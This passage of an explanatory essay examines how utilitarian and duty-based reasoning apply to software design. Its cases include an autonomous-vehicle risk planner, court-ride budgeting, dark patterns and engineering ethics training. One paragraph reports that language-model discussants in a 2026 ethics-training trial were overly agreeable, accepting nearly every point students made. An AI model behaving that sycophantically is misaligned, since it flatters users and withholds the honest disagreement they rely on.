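The planner adds costs for lost time and discomfort. If no valid path exists, it drops those and minimises risk alone.

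The weights can decide which path the car takes. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, his doctoral thesis, pictures a car between a truck and a cyclist. Suppose only the car's passenger and the cyclist are at risk, the worst possible harm is the same on both paths, and the risks of serious injury, per million, are these:

| Path | Passenger | Cyclist | Average | Difference |
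|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the cyclist | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Closer to the truck | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

With equal weights, the car drives closer to the truck, because 3 + 2 is less than 2.5 + 3. For his thesis, Geisslinger took the weights from a survey of 247 people, whose answers implied average weights of 53.5% for total risk, 34.7% for the worst-off and 11.7% for equality. With rounded versions of those weights, the path closer to the cyclist scores 1.69 and the path closer to the truck scores 1.83, so the car drives closer to the cyclist.

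The survey gives some support to the formula. About 81% of participants answered all nine questions in a way that some mix of the three principles could explain, compared with about 7% expected from random answers. But individual weights varied widely, so their average may represent a moral view that few people hold.

The responsibility term, J_R, has a problem as printed. J_B divides everyone's risk by the number of road users, but J_R doesn't. Suppose five people are on the road and one of them, a cyclist who ran a red light, gets a responsibility of 0.3. J_B then adds a fifth of his risk to the cost and J_R subtracts three tenths of it, so the planner would give a path a lower cost for endangering him, unless another term outweighed this. Geisslinger and colleagues say the planner should never do that. Dividing J_R by the number of road users as well would fix the problem, so this may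 just be a slip in the printed formula. The simulations left J_R out because the other road users in them follow fixed paths and never react to the car.

It would also be hard to assign responsibility fairly, because the software can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who runs into the road to escape an attacker.

The maximum acceptable risk is separate from the sum and works much like a side constraint. The planner rules out paths that exceed it before comparing the costs of the rest, so a car stays behind a cyclist if overtaking would be too dangerous. Unlike a strict duty, the limit gives way when every path exceeds it, so the car still has a path to follow. Geisslinger and colleagues don't set a value for it in the paper, because they think society should agree on one. Limiting the risk of each path doesn't cap the risk of a whole journey, just as limiting the risk of each software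 update doesn't cap the total risk of all updates.

### What the planners did in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues ran 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They gave the three principles equal weight and compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only its own car's risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks under each planner, the ethical planner's passengers faced about the same risks as the selfish planner's, while pedestrians and cyclists faced much lower ones. In the accidents that happened in the simulation, however, the ethical and selfish planners did similar harm to other road users, which Geisslinger and colleagues attributed to imperfect risk estimates and the small number of accidents.

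For the thesis, Geisslinger ran 2,000 scenarios with the survey's weights and also tried each principle separately. The figures add up the harm from all the accidents, with pedestrians and cyclists included in "everyone else":

| What the planner minimises | The car itself | Everyone else | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to risk | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
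| Its own risk | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Total risk | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Inequality | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst possible harm | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| All three combined | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |

Most of the reduction in total harm came from taking risk into account at all, since even the selfish planner nearly halved it. The combined planner then cut harm to pedestrians and cyclists by more than half compared with the selfish one. Harm to people in other vehicles rose by 1.07, from 3.16 to 4.23, about twice the rise of 0.51 for the automated car. Geisslinger nevertheless describes the change as shifting harm from pedestrians and cyclists to the automated car.

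The two fairness principles performed badly on their own. Minimising the worst possible harm, whatever its probability, was nearly as bad as ignoring risk, and it did more harm to pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish planner. This is roughly what one would expect from Harsanyi's argument against Rawls, because a planner that ignores probability will accept a likely crash to avoid a remote chance of a worse one.

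Minimising inequality gave pedestrians and cyclists the best result, but compared with minimising total risk, it increased the car's harm by 5.42 and reduced everyone else's by only 0.08. Philosophers call this problem levelling down, in which a planner can make risks more equal by raising the risk of whoever is safest, even if nobody else gains.

Plain utilitarianism did better than the combination on every measure except harm to pedestrians and cyclists. The combination was 0.08 lower on that measure, but its total was 0.31 higher. Each difference is equivalent to less than one serious accident in 2,000 scenarios, so both could easily be due to chance. Because these results barely support adding the fairness terms, the case for them has to rest on argument.

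The simulation is also harder than real traffic in that other vehicles never brake for the car, so a collision is unavoidable in some scenarios. The winners of a 2023 competition on the same platform solved between 36% and 50% of their scenarios.

Moral theory changed the design here, since the principles are part of the code that picks the path. Geisslinger notes that the selfish and ethical paths usually look almost the same in any one scenario and that the difference appears only over many scenarios. He developed the planner at the Technical University of Munich, which had tested it only in simulation when it announced plans to try it on the road with its research vehicle, EDGAR (TUM, 2023).

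### Who gets a ride to court

In the United States, a defendant who misses a court date can be arrested and spend weeks in jail. Some defendants miss court because they can't get there. In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2024) imagine that a public defender's office, which represents people who can't afford a lawyer, has a small budget for free rides to court.

The obvious way to allocate rides to court is to estimate how much a ride would raise each client's chance of appearing, divide by the cost, and fund the highest-scoring rides first. This favors people who live near the court, because their rides are cheaper. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues tested the method on records of court dates from Santa Clara County, California, with a hypothetical budget of $50,000 a year. Average spending was $6.86 per White client and $4.54 per Vietnamese client, because Vietnamese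 clients tend to live farther away.

Researchers in machine learning usually deal with such gaps by imposing a rule, for example that spending or error rates must be equal across groups. In a first version of their work, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021) called these rules deontological, but in the published version they called them axiomatic. The second term is more accurate, because a rule about group averages doesn't specify what the office owes to any particular client, and two clients in the same group can still get very different treatment.

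Chohlas-Wood and colleagues propose asking people how many court appearances they would give up to narrow the gap, and then choosing the policy that scores best. With spending as the only fairness concern, the score is:

Value of a policy = share of clients who appear in court − λ × (the sum, over groups, of the gap between the group's average spending and the overall average)

λ measures how much people care about equal spending. The formula can also give extra weight to clients who often meet the police, since they are more likely to be arrested for missing a court date.

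### A case where the rule and the formula disagree

The published paper includes an invented population of 10,000 clients in two groups of 5,000, one of which lives farther from the court. Every client has a 75% chance of appearing without a ride and always appears with one, so each ride adds 0.25 appearances on average. The budget is $50,000.

Adding prices makes it possible to do the sums by hand. In the near group, 2,000 people need a $10 ride and the rest a $20 ride. In the far group, 1,000 need a $10 ride, 400 need a $25 ride and the rest a $100 ride.

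| Policy | Spending per near client | Spending per far client | Rides | Extra appearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most appearances | $8.00 | $2.00 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Compromise | $6.00 | $4.00 | 3,900 | 975 |
| Equal spending | $5.00 | $5.00 | 3,700 | 925 |
| Equal error rates | $3.09 | $6.91 | 3,091 | 773 |

The equal-error rule requires that, in each group, the same share of the people who need a ride go without one. Here that means giving both groups the same number of rides. So the two fairness rules conflict, and the second results in 152 fewer appearances than the first.

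If the people consulted would give up 10 appearances to narrow the gap by one dollar, the first policy scores 1,000 − 60 = 940, the compromise scores 975 − 20 = 955, and equal spending scores 925. The compromise scores highest, but a rule requiring equal spending would forbid it.

Someone who would give up fewer than 6.25 court appearances to narrow the spending gap by one dollar should prefer the first policy, and someone who would give up more than 25 should prefer equal spending. Anyone who insists on equal spending therefore acts as if a one-dollar gap mattered more than 25 missed court dates. Defenders of equal spending can reply that they aren't weighing equality against appearances, because they think it is wrong for the office to treat the groups differently. But under equal spending, 75 more people miss court than under the first policy, and some of them may go to jail.

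The formula is only as reliable as the value chosen for λ. For one of their simulations, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues give λ as 0.0006 in one place and 0.004 in another. In the case above, 0.0006 amounts to 6 appearances per dollar, and the formula selects the policy with the most appearances. With 0.004, or 40 appearances per dollar, it selects equal spending.

### Whose preferences count

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 297 Americans to choose among five options. The vast majority would give up some court appearances to spend more on the group that lived farther away, who were Black in the survey's version. Preferences varied a lot within both parties, which Chohlas-Wood and colleagues take as evidence against fixed rules. But on average, both Democrats and Republicans wanted roughly equal spending, so an equal-spending rule would have suited the average respondent quite well.

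Few of the respondents are likely to have been defendants facing a missed court date. The method takes the respondents' preferences as its goal, so if they cared nothing for a minority, the best-scoring policy would neglect that minority too. The strongest argument for applying a constraint before the formula is that it would protect such a minority.

The method is also only loosely consequentialist. Its score is based on appearances and a spending gap, whereas a utilitarian would count the days people spend in jail and the jobs they lose. A gap between averages isn't in itself a harm to anyone.

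The formula also doesn't estimate how well rides work. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues assume that everyone who gets a ride appears in court, but earlier research suggests that untargeted rides may not raise attendance at all. For a new programme, they suggest a method that starts by assigning help partly at random and then shifts towards whatever seems to be working. They simulated this 2,000 times with 1,000 clients, who could get a ride, a transit voucher or nothing. It produced better results than assigning help at random throughout, both during the trial and afterwards. This matters morally because a purely random trial keeps giving rides to people who don't need them while others miss court.

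In the simulations, the choice of moral theory changed who got a ride, but the programme is hypothetical. Researchers from the same team, including Chohlas-Wood, Coots and Nudell, have tested a simpler kind of help on real clients. They randomly assigned 4,691 public defender clients to get text reminders of their court dates or no reminders. Courts issued arrest warrants for 9.7% of those who got reminders and 12.4% of the others, or about one fewer warrant for every 37 people sent reminders.

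Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also point out that judges could stop issuing warrants for missed court dates, which might keep more people out of jail than any way of allocating rides. Neither the constraint nor the formula would have led to this option, because both start from a fixed budget for rides.

### Interfaces that steer people

Dark patterns are designs that steer users against their own interests, such as a countdown timer for an offer that won't expire. The EU's Digital Services Act resembles a duty-based theory because it forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users, whether or not anyone is harmed. The EU's AI Act is closer to utilitarianism, as it forbids manipulative AI systems only if they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

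*A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (Ruohonen, Koskinen et al., 2025) applies deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics to six invented software projects, judging each at an early and a later stage. It defines a dark pattern broadly, as any software that gets people to do things they otherwise wouldn't, so some of its cases look quite respectable.

| Project | Early stage | Later stage |
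|---|---|---|
| A privacy trick tested on consenting students | All three accept | All three accept |
| A diabetes app that promotes certain companies' drugs | Only utilitarianism accepts | All three reject |
| A language-learning platform sold to a foreign university | All three accept | Only virtue ethics rejects |
| Fake phishing emails to train university staff | All three accept | Only utilitarianism accepts |
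| A government platform for political discussion | All three accept | All three reject |
| Decoy computers that fool hackers | All three accept | All three reject |

The three theories agree on nine of the twelve stages. On the other three stages, the utilitarian verdict is favorable and the virtue verdict isn't.

In the diabetes case, a software company builds an advice app with hospital doctors. It has secretly made deals with drug companies and written an algorithm that hides cheaper drugs. Ruohonen and colleagues accept the early stage on utilitarian grounds because helping people with diabetes is a good goal, but they reject the later stage because patients end up paying more. By the duty and virtue tests, the company had already acted wrongly when it wrote the algorithm and deceived the doctors.

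In the phishing case, a university's engineers first tell staff about the exercise and then send them harmless fake emails. They later train a language model on the staff's own correspondence and copy the university's website to make the phishing more convincing. Ruohonen and colleagues accept this second exercise on utilitarian grounds, since it made staff more alert, but reject it under the other theories because nobody agreed to that use of their email.

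### Why the verdicts part

Some of the disagreement comes from how Ruohonen and colleagues apply the theories. In their utilitarian analysis, they mainly test whether an action benefits the majority of those affected, rather than which option has the best total outcome. They say the phishing project could have fixed its problems with fairly little effort, probably by asking for consent. If a version with consent would have taught staff nearly as much without the intrusion, a utilitarian should prefer it, and the theories wouldn't disagree about phishing.

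Ruohonen and colleagues' deontological test mostly checks whether an action is legal, which explains their odd verdict on the language platform. Its makers promised the buyer, an Italian university, that it complied fully with Italian law, but it lacked all the standard data protections, and staff spent months adding them. Ruohonen and colleagues did not fault this on duty grounds because it wasn't clear whether anyone would sue over the contract. But a knowingly false promise fails Kant's test, and on Ross's view the makers would owe the university for the repairs even if the mistake was honest.

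Ruohonen and colleagues reach an overall verdict by counting the theories' votes over both stages. The discussion platform gets three votes for its pilot and three against its national launch, where people exploited its manipulative algorithms to spread disinformation and hate speech. They call this a draw, but a good pilot doesn't make up for a harmful launch, and the government needed a verdict on the launch. Voting also lets two theories overrule a duty, which a side constraint is meant to prevent.

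Ruohonen and colleagues conclude that dark patterns aren't always wrong and that people should judge them case by case. This holds under their broad definition, which includes a decoy that wastes a burglar's time. It gives little support to fake countdown timers, which none of the six projects uses and which would fail most of their tests.

This analysis used moral theory only to describe the designs. Nobody built or released any of the six systems, and the four authors wrote both the cases and the verdicts. All four had to agree on each verdict, but they didn't record their initial disagreements. They acknowledge that doing so would have made the analysis more transparent. It would also have shown whether two people applying the same theory to the same interface reach the same verdict.

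## What training exists and what learners gain

Two engineers who apply the same theory to the same interface are more likely to agree if both have been trained to do so. Universities provide most of this training, and a few courses and workshops teach working software developers.

### Inside the computing degree

CS2023 is the current guideline for computer science degrees, from the ACM, the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Its core covers what every computer science student should learn. The ACM lists nine core units on society, ethics and the profession. One of them, "Methods for Ethical Analysis", has three topics: avoiding fallacies in argument, ethical theories and decision-making, and the influence of culture on how people understand and design technology.

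The guideline lets departments choose which theories to teach. Utilitarianism appears once, in the professional ethics unit, on a list of theories about how people create and use technology that also includes instrumentalism and decolonial theory. The core doesn't name deontology. Students will still learn about duties because the same unit covers professional codes, but a department could follow the core without teaching them how to check a design against duties to the people it affects.

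Jones (2016) noted in *Doing the Right Thing* that computing departments had taught ethical, social and professional issues for some time. In *Teaching Ethics in Computing*, a review of 100 papers, Brown, Xie and colleagues (2024) found that teachers disagree about where ethics belongs in the curriculum. Some want it inside technical courses, because it is part of the job and they can tie it to what students are learning that week. Others say that teaching it well takes a philosopher, and many computing teachers do feel unqualified.

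Since 2017, Harvard's Embedded EthiCS program has sent philosophers into computing courses to teach ethics modules. The Harvard Gazette's *Technically, it's possible. Ethically, it's complicated* (2025) describes several. A class on AI planning discussed a 2023 accident in San Francisco in which a driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a self-driving car. The car then dragged her 20 feet while trying to pull over. In a course on systems security, students debated whether a company may booby-trap its data to destroy a thief's computer.

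The booby trap is a good case for both analyses. It might deter thieves, but attackers often work through hijacked computers, so it could wreck an innocent person's machine. A consequence analysis covers how likely and how bad that harm would be. A duty analysis covers whether the company may destroy someone's property without going to court, and whether it could accept a rule that let every company do the same.

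Harvard's introductory course, CS50, is too big for full-group discussion, so philosophers helped add short explanations and questions to the problem sets. After writing a program that recovers deleted files, each student has to describe a case in which recovering data might violate someone's privacy, which takes a few minutes.

The programme was still running in November 2025 and had more requests from computing teachers than it could meet, though its founders had struggled to persuade them in the early days. It has helped other universities, including Stanford, Toronto and the Technion in Israel, start their own programmes, and its director says it can train a new team in a week.

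A student columnist in The Harvard Crimson (2023) asked others about Embedded EthiCS, and many thought that it reached too few people and came second to the technical content. Demand has grown since then, but the second complaint is hard to fix because students notice that the modules are small, and their size is what lets teachers fit them into full courses.

Explore AI Ethics, a directory of teaching materials, lists four skills that the modules cover: spotting an ethical issue, reasoning about it, explaining one's position and designing accordingly. Moral theory helps most with reasoning, so a student may finish with good habits but only a basic grasp of utilitarian or duty-based analysis.

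### Courses for people at work

Stanford's *Ethics, Technology, and Public Policy for Practitioners* is a live online course for engineers, product managers, officials and others whose work affects technology. The spring 2026 course had seven two-hour sessions between May 4 and June 15, and Stanford also offers the course every fall. Learners must apply, and fees are on a sliding scale, with a few scholarships and lower rates for anyone who is unemployed, paying for themselves or living outside a high-income country.

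Each session combines lectures, guest speakers and small discussion groups led by former participants. The topics include surveillance, online abuse, inequality and misinformation, and what professionals can do about them. A self-paced version has the recorded lectures and the readings, but no guests, discussions or certificate.

Fourteen hours is a lot more training than most engineers will ever get. But judging by Stanford's description, the course is mainly about public issues and policy. It would help an engineer see why a default setting matters to society, though it would help less with estimating the cost of a leak or stating a maxim.

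Harvard Online's *Join actor Michael B. Jordan and Harvard Professor Michael Sandel* (2026) advertises Tech Ethics, an on-demand course. Sandel, a political philosopher, has learners state their own values, weigh competing considerations and deal with people who see things differently. Harvard Online aims the course at anyone who uses apps or AI tools, including at work, so it is probably a better introduction to moral argument than to software design. It counts towards a five-course certificate in "power skills".

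### Workshops for whole teams at Google

Both of those courses teach individuals, who then go back to colleagues who haven't taken them. Google's Moral Imagination workshops instead take a team that works together and have it discuss its own product for a day or two. Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2023), in *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination*, describe four steps:

1. **Reflection.** Team members say which values lie behind their work and where those values pull against each other.
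2. **Expansion.** They read a story, written for them, about their technology five or ten years from now. They argue about it in the roles of different people, imagine being any of those people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, and list possible harms.
3. **Evaluation.** Facilitators introduce moral theories in outline, and the team uses them to work through a conflict it has found.
4. **Action.** The team writes objectives for its ordinary planning documents.

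The two analyses come in at the third step. Lange and colleagues think engineering culture is already mostly consequentialist, so the theories are meant to add other kinds of reasons. Facilitators also explain the difference between a consideration that carries some weight in a decision and one that settles it. Ross made much the same distinction with his prima facie duties, but a team can learn it without hearing about him.

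Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2026) report in *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* that early workshops were too philosophically precise, and that words like "deontology" and "virtue" alienated technical staff. Participants who had studied some philosophy at college or sat through corporate ethics training doubted that a particular approach was relevant to their work. Long explanations of where ideas came from left people listening passively. The facilitators replaced the philosophical terms with plain wording meant to convey the same ideas.

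Other problems had little to do with philosophy. In one workshop, the lead facilitator got a fact about the team's system wrong, and several engineers visibly lost interest. They became interested again after a colleague who knew the technology admitted the mistake and explained why the ethical point still held. In another, a senior manager spoke first and justified decisions already made, while junior staff kept quiet. The facilitators then had everyone write down answers before speaking, and by the afternoon junior engineers were challenging the manager. Any team doing an analysis could easily use written answers in the same way.

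Google ran more than 70 of these workshops between 2019 and 2025 for about 1,000 people, or about 14 at a time. Each workshop therefore takes up between 14 and 28 working days of participants' time, plus the facilitators' time. Lange and colleagues had counted over 50 workshops by mid-2023, so the pace seems to have slowed. It isn't clear that the programme has continued since 2025. The later paper lists three of its seven authors as having done the work while at Google, which suggests that they have left.

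Nobody measured what the participants learned. Lange and colleagues analysed facilitators' notes and interviews, and ten workshops that one of them observed, and they acknowledge that facilitators have a stake in the programme's success. The teams had also volunteered. Their most useful finding for other companies is about the fourth step. When a team put its objectives into its planning documents, ethical points kept coming up in later project discussions. Workshops that ended in general discussion usually had little visible effect afterwards.

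### What students intend after a two-hour lecture

Far more people learn moral theory in lectures than in workshops. For *On IS Students' Intentions to Use Theories of Ethics*, Vartiainen and Siponen spent two hours teaching five approaches to 75 computing students at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland: utilitarianism, Kant's ethics, Ross's prima facie duties, virtue ethics and Rawls's veil of ignorance. The students took the ethics course by choice in 2004 or 2005.

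They then applied all five to a case that a computing professional had reported. The head administrator of a mail server discovers that another administrator, an acquaintance, has been reading girls' email. He believes the man is harmless. Should he tell the users, or only have a serious talk with the man?

Vartiainen and Siponen work through the case themselves. In their utilitarian analysis, they weigh the pain that disclosure would cause against the chance that just talking to the snooper wouldn't stop him. In their Kantian analysis, the administrator asks whether he would like to live in a society where nobody told people about such snooping. Behind the veil of ignorance, everyone might agree on a warning first and dismissal for a second offence.

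Finally the students said which theories they would use if this happened to them, if any:

| What the student expected to do | Students | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reject theory and trust intuition or feelings | 13 | 17.3% |
| Trust intuition, which might follow a theory unawares | 16 | 21.3% |
| Use one or more theories deliberately, alongside intuition | 42 | 56.0% |
| Use theories so habitually that they need no deliberate effort | 4 | 5.3% |

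The finding that a majority would use theory deliberately after two hours is probably inflated, and it is better than most lecturers would expect. The students answered by email under their own names, to the researchers running the course exercise. When an answer fitted two rows, Vartiainen and Siponen usually counted it in the higher one. Many students wrote that they would pick a certain theory if they had to, but would rather rely on intuition if free to choose. The four in the last row hadn't mastered anything either, and mostly said that they would need a lot of practice.

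The students also tended to like whichever theory supported the view they already held. This is the study's most worrying result for a team, because someone who learns five theories but uses whichever one supports their existing view has only become better at defending their decisions.

### What the tests measure

These are intentions, and computing ethics teaching produces plenty of similar data. Brown and colleagues found that 69 of their 100 papers evaluated the teaching, mostly through surveys of students' self-ratings, course evaluations, or instructors' reflections. Many papers mentioned how hard it is to measure what students know. Most didn't define "ethics", which must have made measurement harder.

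Jagger, in *The Problem of Teaching Ethical Theory to Computing Undergraduates*, used tests of ability instead. Her first-year students worked through a dilemma with a step-by-step model that included moral theory. She then compared three scores:

- how well their coursework showed that they understood three theories
- how many ethical issues they could find in a computing scenario, and how well
- how they did on the Defining Issues Test, a standard psychological test of moral judgment

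Students who understood the theories better also tended to do better on the other two. Jagger concludes that theory belongs in the course, although students found it hard and many felt they hadn't signed up for philosophy. She points out that the link could run the other way, since students who already reason well about moral questions may find the theories easier to learn. A third possibility is that careful readers do well on all three. Correlations between scores can't separate these explanations, but teaching the theories to a randomly chosen half of the class would have helped considerably.

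A trial from September 2026 reports much larger effects and has a similar gap. In *Ethics Training Agents*, Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026) had 45 science and engineering undergraduates, in groups of three, discuss a product with each other and with three language-model participants. The product was a contact lens that records what its wearer sees, from an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. A fourth model moderated as each group spent about an hour listing the people affected, writing imaginary product reviews in their voices, picking out problems and proposing solutions.

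Before and after the training, students rated themselves on statements such as "I can identify possible downstream consequences of technology decisions". Almost all the changes were increases. Self-rated awareness of ethical issues rose by 1.43 standard deviations and reasoning about consequences by 1.28, where 0.8 is conventionally considered a large effect.

But all 15 groups did the same thing, so there is nothing to compare the gain with. The students knew what the study was for, received about $29 for taking part, and answered the second survey right after an hour of talking about ethics. Most people would rate their awareness higher at that moment. Their self-ratings don't show whether they would have noticed more ethical issues in a real design a month later.

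The trial is also a weaker test of the two analyses than its choice of models suggests, because none of the models was utilitarian. One represented care ethics, which stresses attention to vulnerable people and relationships, another represented duty, and the third represented a "pragmatic" view that favoured efficient, feasible solutions. Seo and colleagues had the duty-based model stress worst-case scenarios, which concern consequences, so the students may not have received a clear statement of either utilitarian or duty-based reasoning.

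The models were also too agreeable to be much use in a debate. They accepted nearly every point students made and objected only when someone denied a value outright, for instance by saying that engineers needn't care about ethics. Students rated their classmates above all three models for contribution, diversity of views and influence on their thinking.

They also complained that the models gave opinions without reasons. The study had two problems that look fixable. Seo and colleagues capped each message at 150 characters to limit reading, which made it hard to explain a duty, and they used GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since overtaken.

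The students gave most of the credit to the first two stages, in which they listed the people affected and wrote reviews from those people's points of view. One said that, as an engineer, they would normally have gone straight to the problem and the solution. If the students are right, most of the gain came from thinking about stakeholders, and the moral theories may have added little.

### What students use when they face a case

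Hedayati Mehdiabadi (2019), in *Facing Computer Ethics Dilemmas*, used forum posts to study the choices of 33 computing students taking a course on professional ethics and 40 students from other subjects taking business ethics and law. Both groups discussed the same cases over nine weeks. In the first, a team has to choose the default privacy setting for a new social network. In the second, a manager wants an app signed off before it has been properly tested. In the third, a programmer builds a quiz for a drug company, and the quiz recommends the company's drug whatever people answer. A woman who took the drug kills herself, possibly because of its side effects.

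| Answer | Computing students (of 33) | Other students (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Make the strictest privacy setting the default | 17 | 14 |
| Make the loosest setting the default, with no mention of telling users | 4 | 9 |
| Refuse to sign off before proper testing | 14 | 4 |
| Sign off if the app isn't safety-critical | 8 | 0 |
| Try to persuade the managers | 0 | 15 |
| The quiz programmer did nothing wrong | 12 | 30 |

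Hedayati Mehdiabadi concludes that the computing students made more ethical choices overall. The quiz case supports this best. The app case is less clear, because fifteen of the other students would have tried to change the managers' minds, which seems at least as good as refusing to sign. Nobody in the computing group suggested this. He noticed this too, and thinks computing students need practice in raising concerns with the people above them.

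The comparison can't show whether the ethics course helped. The computing students differed from the others in subject, technical knowledge and the course they were taking, and any of these could explain the gap.

Their reasons are more informative than the totals. One computing student defended strict privacy by citing the consequences that experts can foresee, then added, "It's our duty to protect users." The student used both kinds of argument without naming either. Of the other students who blamed the quiz programmer, some cited the harm to the woman and others cited his knowingly building a faulty quiz, a reason that would have held even if nobody had taken the drug.

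Some of the computing students used a story from the lectures, about scientists who worked for the Nazis, to argue that the programmer should have questioned his instructions. The story came to mind when they had to answer the usual defence in both groups, that the programmer was only doing his job. Hedayati Mehdiabadi didn't count how many students drew on a moral theory, so we can't conclude from these posts that the theories went unused.

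An earlier paper, *The Ethical Judgement Processes of Students in Computing* (Hedayati Mehdiabadi, 2018), analysed posts by 33 computing students and follow-up interviews with 19 of them. It found that much depended on whether students saw the moral issue as relevant and as their responsibility, and that they decided better when they thought about the end users in a caring way. People who think a question is someone else's responsibility won't get as far as choosing a theory. The facilitators at Google met this obstacle among professionals, who would say that something was a policy decision or that the lawyers would have to weigh in.

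### Whether engineers need the theory

Opponents of teaching moral theory therefore have a good case. An engineer who gets one afternoon of ethics training could spend it on Kant or on three cases from their own product, which they will be working on the next day. Stories are also easy to remember, and theories are hard to learn and easy to use selectively.

There is also a philosophical argument for this approach. The American philosopher John Dewey thought that people settle moral questions by imagining each course of action and how it would turn out, rather than by deducing answers from rules. He called this "dramatic rehearsal", and the Google workshops follow him. Philosophers known as particularists go further, holding that moral conflicts differ too much for any set of principles to guide us. On that view, an engineer gets better at ethics the way a doctor gets better at diagnosis,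 by seeing many cases.

Vartiainen and Siponen, borrowing from the philosopher R. M. Hare, make the best argument against relying on intuition alone. Our intuitions come from our upbringing and education, so they are only as good as those were. Two engineers who were brought up differently will have different intuitions about reading a colleague's email, and if intuition is all they have, they have no way to discuss it further. They also need some principle to treat similar cases alike.

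Cases don't remove the need for moral theory, because somebody has to decide which old case the new one resembles. A crash report from a health diary contains the same sort of information as a patient's file but serves the same purpose as a car's fault log. To choose between the two comparisons, a team has to say whether content or purpose matters more, and why, which is moral theory even if nobody calls it that. Codes of ethics have a related weakness, since they list values without ranking them.

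The Google workshops suggest a compromise of teaching the questions without the philosophers' names. An engineer can ask "who could this hurt, and how badly?" or "could these people have refused?" without knowing who Bentham or Kant was. This is probably enough for most teams, and it leaves time for cases.

Some of the questions change meaning when people simplify them. Reducing Kant's universal-law test to "What if everyone did this?" encourages the usual misreading, in which people picture the bad results. Even Vartiainen and Siponen, who were teaching the theory, had the administrator ask what sort of society he would like to live in. A team that makes this mistake analyzes consequences twice, believes that one analysis was about duties, and is reassured when the two agree.

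So somebody has to know the theory well enough to notice, but not every engineer does. One member of the team, or a reviewer they can call, could take the longer course while everybody else learns the questions and practises on real decisions. That person would then have a good deal of influence over the result, the same worry Winkler raised about the specialist who leads an IEEE 7000 project, so the rest of the team would need to know enough to argue back.

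## Whether analysis changes what engineers decide

A team can learn the theories, analyse a design carefully and still ship the option it had already planned. Researchers have hardly tested whether moral analysis changes that choice. The closest experiment tested a code of ethics, and most of the other evidence comes from surveys and interviews that asked engineers what they did, or would do, when they had an objection.

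### The ACM code experiment

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the ACM's statement that its code serves as a basis for ethical decisions. They first asked fellow researchers for dilemmas from their own work, but the researchers couldn't remember any or didn't want to discuss them. They then built cases from 82 posts on a question-and-answer site for programmers and added some from an older study of business ethics. After trying the cases on nine graduate students, they kept 11, mostly ones that people had disagreed about.

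The participants were 63 students on a software engineering course and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Each imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, and saw a short version of it with a link to the full text. The others read only that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the culture. In each case, participants chose one of two actions or answered that they were unsure.

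McNamara and colleagues found that seeing the code of ethics made no significant difference in any of their 11 cases, for students or professionals. The result stayed the same when they left out the students who had barely looked at the page. They had adapted a 1998 experiment with business students, in which Margaret Anne Cleek and Sherry Lynn Leonard also found no effect. Several studies in other fields, however, found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code.

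The experiment by McNamara and colleagues is weaker evidence than people tend to assume when they cite it. The comparison group had also just read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a code of ethics with a general reminder. With only 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, and opinion evenly split, it would probably have missed any effect smaller than about 27 percentage points. In the case about collecting user data, 56% of the students and professionals who saw the code picked one particular answer, against 42% of those who didn't. That difference could easily be chance, given that there were 11 cases, or it could be a useful effect that 168 people were too few to confirm.

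In some cases a code of ethics also had little room to improve the answers. In one, participants chose between taking work data home on a personal drive and staying late at the office, and 147 of the 168 said they would stay late. Repeating the study with several hundred engineers and harder cases would be cheap, but nobody seems to have done it.

### From reading a code to analysing a design

The participants in the experiment read some principles and then picked an answer, without analysing anything. The result is therefore evidence against reading a list of values at the start of a project and then carrying on as before, but it is only weak evidence against utilitarian and duty-based analysis.

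The experiment also gave participants a fixed pair of answers, so it couldn't measure whether analysis helps people find new options, which is one of its main purposes. In the crash-report example, the duty analysis ruled out sending reports by default, and the team could accept that fairly easily because somebody had thought of stripping out the diary text. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that real decisions rarely have only two options, and that some people may have answered "unsure" because they would have done neither.

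Ayoola, Kuutila and colleagues (2024), in *User Personas Improve Social Sustainability*, came closer to testing part of an analysis. In a randomised experiment with 79 students, they compared two ways of thinking about the people a system affects, personas (short portraits of invented users) and stakeholder maps (diagrams of everyone with an interest in the system). Students who worked with personas gave antisocial features a lower priority. The stakeholder maps had no significant effect.

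This matters for both analyses because each begins with a list of the people affected, and a list alone may have little effect. The diary team might do better to write half a page about the sister whose miscarriage is described in someone else's diary than to list "relatives" as a group. The participants were students setting priorities for an exercise, so the experiment doesn't show that personas would still influence decisions when a team discusses its budget.

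Engineers may also accept one analysis more readily than the other. *Programming Tasks Impact Responses to Moral Dilemmas for Novice Programmers* describes a series of experiments and argues that programming puts people in a deliberate, rule-following frame of mind, which makes them more willing to sacrifice one life to save several in the trolley problem. In *Understanding the Drivers of Unethical Programming Behavior*, Sojer, Alexy and colleagues (2014) studied a more ordinary decision, whether to copy code from the internet when that isn't appropriate. The programmers judged this by its consequences. Their company's ethical climate affected them only indirectly, through what they thought their colleagues would find acceptable.

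If engineers already think in terms of outcomes, they are more likely to learn something new from a duty analysis, but also more likely to dismiss it. Sojer and colleagues advise companies to tell developers about the damage careless copying does and to avoid excessive time pressure, and a team could do the latter without any ethical analysis.

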